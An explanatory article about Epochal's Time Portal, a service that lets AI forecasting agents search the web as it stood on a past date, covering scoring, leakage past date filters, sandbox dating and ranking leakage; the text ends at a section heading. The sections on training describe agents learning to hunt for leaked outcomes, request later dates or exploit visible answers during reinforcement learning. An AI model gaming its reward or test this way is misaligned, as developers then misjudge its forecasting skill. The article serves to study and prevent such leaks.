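# Epochal's Time Portal: training and testing AI forecasters on the web as it stood on a past date

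## What Time Portal is and what it is for

Time Portal is a search service that shows AI agents the web as it stood at a chosen moment in the past. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as web search, to carry out a task. If the user sets the service to noon on 3 March 2014, the agent gets only pages that existed by then. Its purpose is to let agents practise forecasting. The agent estimates how likely an event is, using only what people could have read at the time. The person running the exercise already knows what happened, so they can mark the answer.

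Time Portal, built by the company Epochal, has three parts. A search tool finds old pages that match a query, and a page-fetch tool opens a page as it existed on the chosen date. A sandbox, an isolated Linux computer, lets the agent run programs, and Epochal sets its clock, software and downloadable packages back to the same date. Time Portal makes no forecasts of its own, as 东方财富网's *xAI三名元老创办Epochal押注AI预测 称“超人类水平的预测将重塑几乎所有行业* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, notes. Customers connect their own agents to Time Portal.

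### The company and its argument

Guodong Zhang, Zihang Dai and Manuel Kroiss announced Epochal and Time Portal on 24 November 2026. All three were on the founding team that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, presented in July 2023. *xAI联创张国栋戴自航创业，90天搓出互联网时光机* (2026), a profile by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, describes their careers. Zhang, now Epochal's chief executive, was responsible for much of the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of xAI's Grok models. Dai had helped create Transformer-XL and XLNet, two well-known language-model designs of 2019, and Kroiss had worked at DeepMind on AlphaStar, which reached grandmaster level at the video game StarCraft II. They left xAI around March 2026, soon after its merger with SpaceX.

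Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources, reported that Zhang has put $100 million of personal funds into Epochal. Retellings of the report differ on whether Zhang has already paid the money in or intends to. *Three xAI co-founders launch Epochal to teach AI to predict the future* (Constantin, 2026) adds that nobody has named another investor. Epochal declined to discuss its funding, according to Kommersant's *Выходцы из xAI Илона Маска запустили ИИ-стартап для предсказания будущего* (2026).

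Epochal built Time Portal in about 90 days, and Zhang calls it a warm-up project. The company's larger plan is to build a frontier model that helps people make decisions, so it presumably wants the archive for its own training at least as much as for its customers.

In making the case for Time Portal, Epochal first argues that today's models learn from an internet that already shows how things turned out, whereas people have to choose before they know the result. A model in training reads about an election and its winner together, or about a bankruptcy along with journalists' later explanations for it. This slightly overstates the difference, since many web pages were written before the outcome and record honest uncertainty. But training mixes pages of every date, and ordinary pretraining doesn't require the model to weigh only the evidence available on a given day and commit to a numerical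 forecast.

Epochal's slogan for its remedy is "time as the universal verifier". AI developers have had great success training models on mathematics and programming, partly because a computer can check a sum or test a program. Most questions in business or politics have no answer to check against when they are asked. Epochal's idea is that the answers become available with time, so somebody can now look up what people were unsure about in 2014.

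That is true of many questions, with two reservations. First, outcomes are a much noisier check than test cases, so a trainer needs many more of them. A failed test proves that a program has a fault, but a forecaster who gave an event a 70% chance is not proved wrong if it doesn't happen. Second, past events can't directly grade an agent's forecasts about choices nobody made. A firm choosing between two factory sites wants to know what would follow from each, but it can observe only what followed from the one it picked. This matters for Epochal's claim that every decision is a forecast, which is its reason for expecting superhuman forecasting to reshape almost every industry.

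Developers can try a limited version of Time Portal for free, in an online playground or from their own code. For use from code, Epochal provides a command-line tool, client libraries for Rust and Python, and a server for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to AI agents. Epochal offers an enterprise version on request. The reporter for 量子位 tried the free version and found that, as of 28 November 2026, it worked only in the US.

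### Replaying a question whose answer is known

A forecasting question asks whether a stated event will happen by a stated date, and is worded precisely enough that people who disagree now will later agree on the answer. A product image accompanying Le Monde Informatique's *Trois cofondateurs de xAI lancent Epochal, une start-up spécialisée dans l’IA prédictive* (2026) shows the example of whether a computer can beat a chess champion, asked as of 31 December 1995.

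That question would need more precise wording before anyone could score an answer to it. IBM's computer Deep Blue won a game at normal tournament speed against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996. It lost that match, then won the rematch in May 1997. So the answer to "Will a computer win a tournament-speed game against the world champion by the end of 1996?" is yes, but it would be no if the question said "match" instead of "game". An agent could reason very well about chess computers in 1995 and still get a bad mark because the question's writer had not decided whether they meant a game or a match.

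Prediction markets produce large numbers of precisely defined questions. On these exchanges, the best known of which are Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts on future events. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 80% will pay 70 cents for it, and such buying pushes the price up. The price is therefore a rough running estimate of the probability, though fees and thin trading distort it. Someone training a forecaster gets a written rule for settling each question and a price to compare with the agent's answer. The questions were also written before the outcome was known. A person who writes a question today about chess in 1995 has chosen the subject because of Deep Blue, and that choice hints at the answer. Epochal drew on both exchanges for its own test of Time Portal, which used 347 questions.

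A question is resolved once its outcome is known. Replaying a resolved question means asking an agent the question as if it were still open, with only the information available at that time. The agent may see nothing from after a set moment, called the replay date. In the chess example, the trainer sets the replay date to 31 December 1995. The agent searches, reads what it finds, may run a calculation in the sandbox, and states a probability, which the trainer then compares with what happened. An agent that searches for evidence and then states a probability for a future event is called a forecasting agent.

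A replay is also called a backtest, a term from finance. Faisal (2026), in *Three xAI Co-Founders Launch Epochal With $100 Million to Teach AI*, compares it to the way traders test a strategy on old market data before they risk money on it. Backtesting is easier for traders because a price history is a column of dated numbers that anyone can cut off at a given row. A forecasting agent's evidence may be anything on the web, where pages change after publication, disappear, or show current headlines beside a ten-year-old article.

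An archive for replays has to store captures. A capture is a copy of a web page together with the time a crawler, a program that visits and saves web pages, fetched it. One address can have thousands of captures. A newspaper's front page, for example, changes every few minutes, and an agent working at a replay date needs the front page as it stood at that moment.

Leakage is information from after the replay date that reaches the agent. It can be as obvious as a 1997 report on Kasparov's defeat appearing in a search set to 1995, or as small as one line in a sidebar. Either way, the agent's score no longer measures foresight, because the agent has partly looked up the answer.

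Even if an archive has no leakage, the agent may still have the answer because its language model learned it in training. A model's knowledge cutoff is the date at which its training data ends. Every current language model has a cutoff decades after 1997 and has learned a great deal about Deep Blue, so the chess question illustrates how Time Portal is used but would be nearly worthless as a test. A clean test needs an event that happened after the model's knowledge cutoff and before today. For a recent model, that period covers only months of the thirty-year archive.

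### Scoring a forecast

A probability forecast is rarely just right or wrong, so the trainer needs a rule for scoring it against the outcome. The usual rule is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The agent's score is the average over all its questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not.

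Because the error is squared, an agent gets its best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes. Suppose the true chance of an event is 0.7. An agent that says 0.7 will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 the other three, for an average of 0.21. An agent that says 0.9 will score 0.01 when the event happens and 0.81 when it does not, for a worse average of 0.25.

| Stated probability | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not | Average when the true chance is 0.7 |
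|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The first and third rows have the same average, so an agent that correctly leans towards yes but overstates the probability at 0.9 scores no better than one that has learned nothing and answers 0.5 to every question.

In general, if the true chance is *q* and the agent says *p*, the expected score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which rearranges to *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the agent can't change it. The second is the penalty for misstating the chance, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper.

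The first term also makes it misleading to compare Brier scores across different sets of questions. When an event has a true chance of 0.95, even a perfect forecaster averages 0.0475, and a mediocre one can stay below 0.1. A score of 0.1 on questions about whether sitting ministers will still hold office next week may reflect less skill than 0.2 on close elections. Comparing two agents by their scores requires giving them the same questions and the same information. Replays make that easy, since a trainer can put the same question to any number of agents at the same replay date.

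They also help with the noise. Suppose the true chance is 0.7, and one agent forecasts 0.7 while an overconfident one forecasts 0.9. The event happens on seven questions out of ten, and on those the overconfident agent gets the better score, 0.01 against 0.09. Its average score is worse by 0.04, but the difference on a single question typically strays from that average by about 0.18. It takes roughly 84 independent questions for the expected gap to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously. If the overconfident agent forecasts 0.8 instead of 0.9, it takes 336. Questions are often not independent, either. Twenty questions about one election may all depend on the same last-minute swing.

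Collecting a few hundred outcomes from live questions can take months, and a developer who changes the agent every week cannot wait that long to learn whether each change helped. FutureSearch's *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* describes how the company, which builds forecasting agents, deals with this. At the time of writing, its agent ranked first among 163 bots in the summer 2026 tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus, and the company had done most of the work behind that ranking on questions that had already resolved. FutureSearch still treats live tournaments as the test of record, because nobody knows the outcomes yet and the company cannot grade its own work.

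## Why later information must be hidden, and why date filters fail to hide it

Leakage raises an agent's score without improving its forecasting. An agent trained on replays with leakage also learns to look for answers instead of weighing evidence.

### Harm to scores

Chai, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting*, measured how much agents gain by looking answers up. They tested five language models with web search on the same 61 resolved questions, once with all of today's web available and once with a separate language model removing anything that revealed the answer or carried a date after the replay date. On the open web, four models scored between 61 and 69 out of 100, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 48. With that material removed, all five scored between 23 and 35.

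The comparison uses a web with no date limit, so a replay with a date filter would probably gain less. Part of the drop may also come from lost evidence, since the filtering model had the answers and could discard a legitimate early article that hinted at one. Even on the open web, the agents scored well below 100. Some pages had disappeared or gone behind paywalls, some searches missed the answer, and agents sometimes misread the answer when they found it. A score from a leaky replay therefore depends partly on how good the agent is at finding the answer.

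Leakage can change how agents rank as well as raise their scores. In this experiment, the only change in ranking was that GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 swapped places. But *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) points out that some systems may exploit such flaws more than others. For example, if a developer doubles the number of searches an agent may make, the agent's score could rise simply because it finds more leaked answers.

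In finance this problem is called look-ahead bias. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, defines it as inadvertent access to future information, which produces results that don't hold up in real markets. An obvious example is a strategy that uses a day's closing price to decide whether to buy at that morning's opening price. The bias is harder to spot when a company has revised its accounts. Enron restated several years of earnings, and Paleka and colleagues note that many databases no longer hold the original figures. If a trading agent were tested on a date before the restatement but given the restated accounts, it would seem to have recognized that Enron's reported earnings were wrong.

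Firms use backtests to decide which strategies to fund, so results inflated by these mistakes lead to financial losses, as *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) explains. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) adds that backtested returns often collapse when trading continues past the period covered by the model's training data. Both papers mainly concern leakage from a model's training, which is separate from leakage through the data an agent reads. For the data an agent reads, the remedy in finance is to keep every figure as it stood on each date, even if it was later revised. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), another survey, calls for the same in tests of forecasting agents, because otherwise the results mix a model's ability with the information it happened to have.

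### Harm to training

Developers often train forecasting agents by reinforcement learning. The agent makes several attempts at a question, each attempt receives a reward, and training adjusts the model to behave more as it did in the attempts with the highest rewards. A common reward is one minus the squared error of the forecast. Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.7. An agent that weighs the evidence perfectly and answers 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.79. An agent that finds a report of the outcome can answer 0 or 1 and get the full 1.0. Training then makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever it did to find the report.

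In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) let their agent choose its own searches during training, so the reward shapes its queries as well as its probabilities. If later information leaked into the search results, the agent could learn to word its queries to find news of the outcome, which does not yet exist for a live question. The researchers treat leakage as the main threat to the validity of their work and pass everything the agent retrieves through three layers of checks.

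Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, tested how leaks affect training. They had a language model write forecasting questions from news articles. They told it not to include the answers, but more than 40% of the questions that passed a first selection contained the answer word for word. An 8-billion-parameter model became worse at forecasting when trained on 30,000 unfiltered questions, but improved when trained on 30,000 questions that had gone through a step to remove leaks. The researchers suggest that the model trained on unfiltered questions may have learned shortcuts.

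The leaks in that experiment were in the questions, where the model could hardly miss them. Leaks in search results take more effort to exploit, so they may do less damage. *LANPO* (2025) describes a similar failure outside forecasting. When a model could see the correct answer to a problem during reinforcement learning, its training accuracy rose sharply but its test accuracy did not. A developer who watches only the training scores could therefore think the model is improving when it is exploiting a leak.

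### What a date filter checks

The easiest way to hide later information is a date filter. Adding "before:2021-11-18" to a Google search returns only pages that Google dates before that day. Google estimates one date for each web address from clues such as when it first indexed the page and what dates appear in the text, and the filter checks only that date. When the agent opens the address, it receives the page as it is today, which may include information added after the cutoff.

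Paleka and colleagues warned in 2025 that date filters are unreliable because publishers update pages without changing the publication date, old articles appear beside new comments, advertisements and sidebars, and search engines often don't know when a page first appeared. When they searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and limited the results to January to September of that year, they got a page dated 14 January that highlighted the prize. They also suspected ranking leakage, in which later events affect the order of results. A search for "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the COVID-19 pandemic.

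### Counting the leaks

El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) made the first systematic count of how common the problem is, in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments and set the replay date for each to the day the question opened. They had a language model write 10 to 20 search queries per question, ran the queries on Google with its date filter, and fetched about 100 pages per question. They did the same on DuckDuckGo, which gave usable results for 389 of the questions, with about 89 pages for each.

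About a third of the pages from each search engine contained something from after the replay date. Some of this was harmless, such as a recent year in a copyright notice. To identify the serious cases, the researchers had a language model, gpt-oss-120b, score each page from 0 to 4. A page scored 0 if it contained no later information that mattered to the question.

| Score | What the page gives away | Google: questions with at least one page at this score or higher | DuckDuckGo: the same |
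|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Later information on the topic that wouldn't change a forecast | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| 2 | A weak hint | 94.1% | 96.1% |
| 3 | Strong evidence, or the answer to part of the question | 71.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | The answer | 41.0% | 54.8% |

To check the model's scoring, two people scored 134 of the pages by the same rules. If 0 and 1 count as the same score, the model's scores matched theirs on 76% of these pages and were usually only one step away on the rest. Its F1 score for detecting pages that reveal the answer was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of such pages that the model found with the share of its flagged pages that did reveal the answer. The researchers also used these 134 pages while refining the model's instructions, so the match rate on other pages may be somewhat lower.

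That is decent accuracy for a single page, but the table counts a question as leaking if any one of its roughly 100 pages leaks. If the model wrongly marked 1 page in 200 as containing the answer, at random, it would flag about 39% of questions that had no leak. 134 pages are too few to rule out an error rate that low, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But random errors at that rate would produce only about 1.3 marked pages per flagged question. The average was 2.6 in a subset of 93 flagged questions that the researchers used for a later test, so random errors are unlikely to explain most of the result.

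### Four ways past the filter

The researchers traced the leaks to four mechanisms. The simplest is that someone updates an old page. One question, opened in November 2021, was whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental ballistic missile before 2024. The date filter returned a database of missile launches that first appeared in 2017 but, by the time of the audit, listed launches through 2023. Chai and colleagues give the example of Yahoo Finance's page of Apple's past share prices. The page keeps the same address and the same date in the search index while its price table grows every trading day, so it can contain the price a forecaster is asked to predict.

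A list of related articles can leak later information even when the article itself hasn't changed. For the same North Korean question, the filter returned a 2016 article whose main text contained nothing from after the replay date. But the list of related articles beside it included a snippet about a launch in December 2023, which settled the question.

A page can reveal the answer by not mentioning an event. For a question from October 2021 on whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a CNN timeline of conflict between the two countries from 1951 to 2025. The timeline mentions no war, so a reader can infer that none had broken out by 2024. The researchers never scored such a page above 3, because a missing event is weaker evidence than a reported one. A filter set to 2021 should have excluded this page, since its address contains "2025/06".

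A page's own date can also be wrong. For a November 2021 question on whether another state would join NATO before 2024, the filter returned a page labelled as last updated in 2020, but its text stated that Finland had joined in 2023. A common second check, in which software reads the date printed on each page and drops any dated after the question, would miss such a page.

Older replay dates had more leakage, probably because older pages have had longer to collect updates and new sidebars. For questions that opened in 2021 and 2022, 46% to 48% of pages contained later information, depending on the search engine. The share fell to 31% to 35% for 2023 and was still 27% to 28% for 2025; there were no questions from 2024. Replaying 2005 or 2015 with a date filter would probably produce even more leakage, though the audit didn't go back that far.

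### The effect on a forecaster's score

El Lahib and colleagues next tested whether the leaks change forecasts. They gave gpt-oss-120b different groups of the pages they had found through Google and had it forecast the answers to 93 yes-or-no questions that opened in 2025, after the model's training data ends.

| Pages given to the model | Average number of pages | Mean Brier score | Median Brier score |
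|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.244 | 0.090 |
| Score 0, no later information | 73.5 | 0.242 | 0.102 |
| Scores 2 to 4 | 9.6 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Scores 3 and 4 | 4.8 | 0.108 | 0.014 |
| Score 4 only | 2.6 | 0.129 | 0.014 |

With clean pages the model scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. With about five strongly leaking pages it scored 0.108. The median of 0.014 means that on a typical question the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 88%, and a minority of bad misses pulled the mean up. The model did worse with only the pages that reveal the answer than when it also had pages that scored 3, probably because the extra pages helped it avoid misreading a single snippet.

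The researchers chose these 93 questions because each had at least one page that revealed the answer, so the result shows what happens when the answer is available and can't be generalized to all questions. The clean pages also barely changed this model's score, which was 0.244 with no pages. A forecaster that made better use of clean pages would have less to gain from leaks, and such forecasters exist. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) found that searching a screened collection of pages improved the Brier scores of all eight models tested. In addition, gpt-oss-120b had the answers when it sorted the pages. If it wrongly labelled some accurate early predictions as leaks, those pages would have helped the forecasts without containing any later information.

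The figures still allow a rough estimate of what leakage does to a whole test. Suppose an agent scores 0.108 on the 41% of questions for which Google returned the answer, and 0.242 on the rest:

0.41 × 0.108 + 0.59 × 0.242 = 0.187

The agent's average improves from 0.242 to 0.187, but none of that 0.055 gain comes from forecasting skill. For comparison, the agent that Afifi and colleagues trained beat four leading models by 0.002 to 0.032.

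This calculation assumes that the 41%, which comes from questions of every year and type, also holds for questions like the 93 in the test, and that the agent reads the leaking pages. If 5 pages in 100 leak and an agent opens 10 at random, it will open at least one leaking page about 42% of the time. An agent that picks the pages most relevant to its question may well open one more often. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low because it leaves out the further 30% of questions for which Google returned strong evidence but not the answer.

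### Leakage through the choice of questions

Even perfect filtering can't hide what an agent can deduce from the question itself. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a developer could replay the question in 2025 with a known answer. But a yes could not have been confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100, so an agent that knows the replay is taking place in 2025 can deduce that the answer is no. At least 3.8% of the questions in one 2024 dataset had settled early in this way. Paleka and colleagues propose using only questions for which every possible outcome could have been confirmed by the time of the replay.

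Questions written afterwards from news reports can also hint at their own answers, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. One dataset asks whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even weak classifiers used such shortcuts to reach accuracies above 80% on the dataset's yes-or-no questions.

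### Screening pages after the search

Developers can keep the date filter and add a check of each page's text. Wang and colleagues use the search engine's date limit only to narrow the candidates. They then fetch each page, and a language model that isn't given the question or the answer checks whether the text was public before the replay date. The model withheld 16% of 302,561 pages because they contained later information or their timing was unclear. The replay date was 1 July 2026, only months before the paper appeared. *ForecastGym* (2026) also reports leakage with date filters applied after the event.

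When a developer screens out a page because somebody has updated it, the agent also loses what the page originally said. Paleka and colleagues point out that the original may have been misleading, for instance an article that confidently predicted the wrong outcome. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that article, so removing it makes the replay easier than the real task. To recover the original text, the developer needs a capture from before the replay date. El Lahib and colleagues also recommend dated snapshots of the web, though they didn't test how well a forecaster does with them.

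## Searching and reading the web at a past date

### One question from start to finish

The Bank of England publishes its interest-rate decisions at noon London time, along with the votes of the nine members of its rate-setting committee. Before the decision of 7 August 2025, a forecaster could have asked whether at least three members would vote to leave the rate unchanged. Four did, more than most analysts had expected. Suppose a trainer now wants to replay that question in Time Portal.

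The trainer first sets the replay date to noon London time on 7 August 2025. Web archives usually stamp their captures in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which is an hour behind London in summer, so noon in London is 11:00 UTC. A trainer who enters 12:00 UTC instead gives the agent an hour of news reports about the vote.

The agent receives the question and sends a query, perhaps "Bank of England August vote split forecast". The search tool returns matching old pages, such as newspaper previews, notes by bank economists and the minutes of the June meeting. The agent chooses a preview and passes its address to the fetch tool, which returns the page as it stood that morning. If the preview names two undecided members, the agent can search for their recent speeches.

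It might then copy the votes from earlier meetings into the sandbox and write a short program to count how often three or more members disagreed with the majority. Finally, it gives a probability, such as 0.35. The event happened, so the Brier score is (0.35 − 1)² = 0.42.

Many web archives can't support the first of these steps, because they have no search by content. Jackson and colleagues (2016) describe browsing by address as the most popular way into web archives, and in many cases the only one. The user enters the address of a page, moves back and forth between its captures, and follows links to other pages of the period. In a 2007 survey by the National Library of the Netherlands, users of web archives requested full-text search more than any other feature, according to *Summary of "Temporal Search in Web Archives"* (2022). An agent limited to browsing by address could start from a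 newspaper's front page and follow links, but it would probably never reach an economist's note on a site it didn't already know.

### Connecting an agent

Besides the command-line tool, client libraries and Model Context Protocol (MCP) server that Faisal lists, Time Portal has an API, 量子位 reports.

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of requests that one program can send to another. For example, a trainer's software might send a query and a replay date and get back a list of pages. A client library wraps those requests in functions, so a Python programmer can run a search with one line of code. With a command-line tool, a person or an agent types the request as a text command, which is convenient for the many agents that already work this way. The MCP server gives the agent's software a list of available tools, with a description of each and the inputs it needs, and the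 language model chooses which tool to call. The online playground is a web page for trying searches by hand.

With any of these, the trainer should fix the replay date somewhere the agent can't change it. If the agent fills in the date each time it searches, it can ask for a later one, and training may reward it for doing so. The trainer also has to remove any other source of current information, such as ordinary web search, which would still let the agent look up the answer. Some AI services also insert today's date into the model's instructions, and Time Portal can't prevent that.

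### Which capture the agent gets

An archive rarely has a capture from the exact second of the replay date, so it needs a rule for choosing another. The Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, returns the capture nearest to the requested time, whether earlier or later. The site oldweb.today, which displays old pages in old browsers, also looks for the closest match, according to Rhizome's *Cyberspace, the old-fashioned way*. This works well for someone who wants to see Yahoo's home page from October 1996 and doesn't mind if the capture is a week off.

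Time Portal returns the latest capture of a page from before the replay date. 量子位 reports that Time Portal rejects a capture made even 72 seconds too late and goes back to an earlier one. If there is no earlier capture, Time Portal reports the page as missing.

Suppose an archive has two captures of a newspaper's front page from 7 August 2025, made at 11:58:30 and 12:01:12 London time. If the replay date is 12:00:00 that day, the first capture was made 90 seconds before it and the second 72 seconds after. An archive that serves the nearest capture would return the second, which may already carry the result of the vote. Time Portal would return the first, which says that a decision is due at noon.

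Those 72 seconds matter when an outcome becomes public at a specific moment, as with a lottery draw, a court ruling or a company's quarterly results. Market prices can move within seconds of such news, so a trainer who compares the agent's forecast with a prediction market's price at noon has to cut off the agent's information at noon too. The same 72 seconds will rarely matter for a question about whether a company will go bankrupt within a year.

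Serving the nearest capture does more harm on pages that crawlers seldom visit. Suppose an archive captures a page at regular intervals and the replay date falls at random between two captures. Half the time, the nearest capture was made after the replay date, by a quarter of an interval on average. Serving the last capture before the replay date avoids this, but that capture is half an interval old on average.

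| Time between captures | Nearest capture: average time after the replay date, when it is later | Latest earlier capture: average age |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 30 days | 7.5 days | 15 days |
| 1 year | 3 months | 6 months |

If captures are evenly spaced, the nearest one is on average a quarter of an interval before or after the replay date. The strict rule doubles that average distance to half an interval. Real crawls are less regular, and a random date is more likely to fall in a long gap than a short one, so the typical page is even staler.

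The strict rule also excludes some pages that people could read at the time, so an agent can have less evidence than a forecaster had that day. If a newspaper published a preview at 9:00 and a crawler first captured it at 15:00, an agent with a noon replay date can't read it, although anyone could have read it at noon. According to Constantin, Epochal says its archive is precise to the minute on busy sites, so the losses probably fall mostly on local newspapers, company pages and specialist blogs.

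An agent replaying the chess question may find no pages, because the question's replay date is 31 December 1995 and 量子位 gives the archive's span as 1996 to 2026. But Faisal says the archive goes back more than 30 years, in which case it could hold some pages from before that date.

The rule is simple enough for a trainer to apply to other archives. The Memento Project, a collaboration between Los Alamos National Laboratory and Old Dominion University, developed a protocol for requesting a web page as it was at a given time, and most public web archives support it. The archive's reply includes the capture time, so the trainer's software can discard a capture that is too late and request an earlier one. oanor's *Wayback Machine API*, a commercial lookup service, also returns the exact time of each capture.

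The check has to cover every file that makes up the page. Archives often store a page's text, images and scripts separately, and may have fetched them months apart. If an archive displays a 2014 article with a box of headlines fetched in 2016, the headlines leak later news even though the article itself was captured early enough.

### A computer set to the same date

The agent needs a sandbox because many forecasts benefit from a calculation, and a computer with current software contains much information about the present. The Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网 gives the most detailed description of Epochal's sandbox in *xAI 三杰造了台「互联网时光机」* (2026). The sandbox is a micro virtual machine, a small simulated computer with its own operating system. Epochal controls its web access, clock, software and packages.

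If the clock showed today's date, the agent could see that the question's deadline had passed. Its programs could also give wrong results, such as a negative number of days left until the deadline.

Setting the clock back prevents programs in the sandbox from connecting normally to today's encrypted websites. A computer whose clock reads 2014 rejects a security certificate issued in 2026 because the certificate is not yet valid. Epochal doesn't want the programs to reach today's websites anyway. According to 雷峰网, all the programs' web requests go through Epochal's gateway, which returns only pages from before the replay date. Without the gateway, the agent could download today's news with a one-line program, even if the search and fetch tools hid it.

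The sandbox runs Ubuntu, a version of Linux whose releases are numbered by year and month, so Ubuntu 24.04 came out in April 2024. If an agent with a 2014 replay date checked its version and found 24.04, it would know that the true date was at least ten years later. *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use* (2025) notes more generally that programs' time stamps and version numbers indicate a date, even when nobody has tried to control what an agent can see.

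Libraries, the shared collections of code and data that programs rely on, can reveal specific outcomes as well as the year. Most computers work out local times from a public database of time zones, which volunteers update when governments change the rules. An agent with a replay date in early 2016 might have to forecast whether Turkey will put its clocks back that autumn. Turkey announced in September that it would stay on summer time permanently. The database as it stood in early 2016 puts Istanbul two hours ahead of UTC in December 2016, but today's version puts it three hours ahead, which gives the answer to any agent that looks it up.

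Changes like this are common. Artificial Wasteland's *The Future Has a Version Number* examined all 249 archived releases of the database and found 512 clock changes that were missing from the latest release at the time they took effect. Few people ask forecasting questions about clock changes, so leaks of this kind probably matter less often than leaks in web pages.

The agent can also install packages, which are bundles of software that others have published. The sandbox supports pip for Python packages, npm for JavaScript packages and apt for Ubuntu packages. If pip offered today's packages, an agent with a 2021 replay date could install the current version of holidays, a Python package that lists public holidays by country. That version includes a United Kingdom holiday on 19 September 2022 for the state funeral of Queen Elizabeth II, which answers the earlier question about whether she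 would live to be 100. Even a package's name can reveal later events, so a replay set in November 2019 should not offer packages for downloading COVID-19 case counts.

Language models have learned mostly from recent code, so some of the programs an agent writes will fail on the older software in a replay. For example, Python programmers now often use f-strings to insert values into text, but Python didn't have f-strings until December 2016. In a replay set in 2014, a program that uses them stops with an error. The agent then has to rewrite the program or give up on a calculation it could easily have done for a live question. A trainer who finds that an agent forecasts worse in older replays should check whether its programs ran.

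Software from the right year doesn't always exist, either. The first version of Ubuntu appeared in October 2004, pip in 2008 and npm in 2010. For the 1995 chess question, Epochal can set the clock correctly but must use later software or a different operating system.

A current model knows enough to recognise a replay of an early date such as 1995, since no language model could have been browsing the web then. 雷峰网's statement that an agent in the sandbox cannot tell a replay from the real past is therefore too strong for early dates. The outlet also argues that an agent that recognises the simulation will answer from memory, but a model that remembers the outcome may use it whether or not it recognises the simulation. The sandbox can keep later information out of the agent's tools, which is useful even if the agent knows it is in a replay.

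### Ranking leakage

Even if every page and program predates the replay date, ranking leakage can still reveal something about later events, as it may have in the search for "wuhan".

Suppose that in 2019 a county newspaper reports on the opening of a library and quotes an obscure councillor, Anna Reed. In 2021 Reed wins the race for state governor, and thousands of websites link to the old article. A trainer sets the replay date to June 2019 and asks an agent who will win that race. The agent searches for promising local politicians, and the library article comes first because the search engine ranks pages with many links higher and counts the links made since 2021. The article doesn't mention the election and really was captured in 2019, so a check of its date or text would find nothing wrong, but its position in the results still suggests that Reed is someone to watch.

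For example, suppose that 50 councillors looked equally promising in 2019 and that one of them went on to win. If only information from 2019 affects the order of search results, the winner has a 1 in 50 chance of coming first. If later fame puts the winner first in 60% of such searches, an agent that always picks the first result is right 60% of the time. Training on these replays would reward the agent for trusting the first result, but on a live question with 50 similar candidates, an agent that did so would be right only 2% of the time.

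雷峰网 reports that Time Portal uses both keyword search and vector search. Later information can affect the rankings in either, even if the search engine ignores links.

Keyword search looks for pages that contain the words of the query, and commonly gives rare words more weight. One standard weight is the logarithm of the ratio of all pages to pages that contain the word. Suppose Reed's surname appears on one page in a million up to 2019, but on one in a thousand across the whole archive. Its weight in a 2019 replay should be ln(1,000,000) ≈ 13.8, but if the search engine counts pages from every year, the weight is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9. Reed's later fame would then tend to push pages that match her name down the results, so the order would depend on events after the replay date. To avoid this, the search engine has to count only pages from before that date.

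Vector search finds pages similar in meaning to the query, even if they use different words. A language model converts the query and each page into a list of numbers, called a vector, and the search engine returns the pages whose vectors are closest to the query's. A model trained on recent text may place pages about Reed closer to pages about governors, or pages about Wuhan closer to pages about viruses, than a model trained in 2019 would have. This can happen even if the archive contains no page from after the replay date. The cleanest remedy is a model trained only on text from before that date, but a service that covers 30 years would need many such models, and the early ones would have little text to learn from.

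雷峰网 explains how Epochal adjusts its searches to the number of pages available from each period, but not how it ranks matching pages. It doesn't say whether links or popularity affect the ranking, whether word counts exclude text from after the replay date, or what text the vector model was trained on. Without those details, a customer can't rule out ranking leakage by inspecting the pages Time Portal returns.

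A customer can still test for ranking leakage by choosing groups of people who were equally obscure at the replay date, one of whom later became famous, and running searches that should match everyone in the group. Without leakage, the future celebrity in a group of 50 should rank first in about 2% of searches. A much higher share would suggest leakage, provided that the people were equally prominent at the time and the archive covers them equally well.

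## How the archive is built and where its pages come from

### What Epochal's figures count

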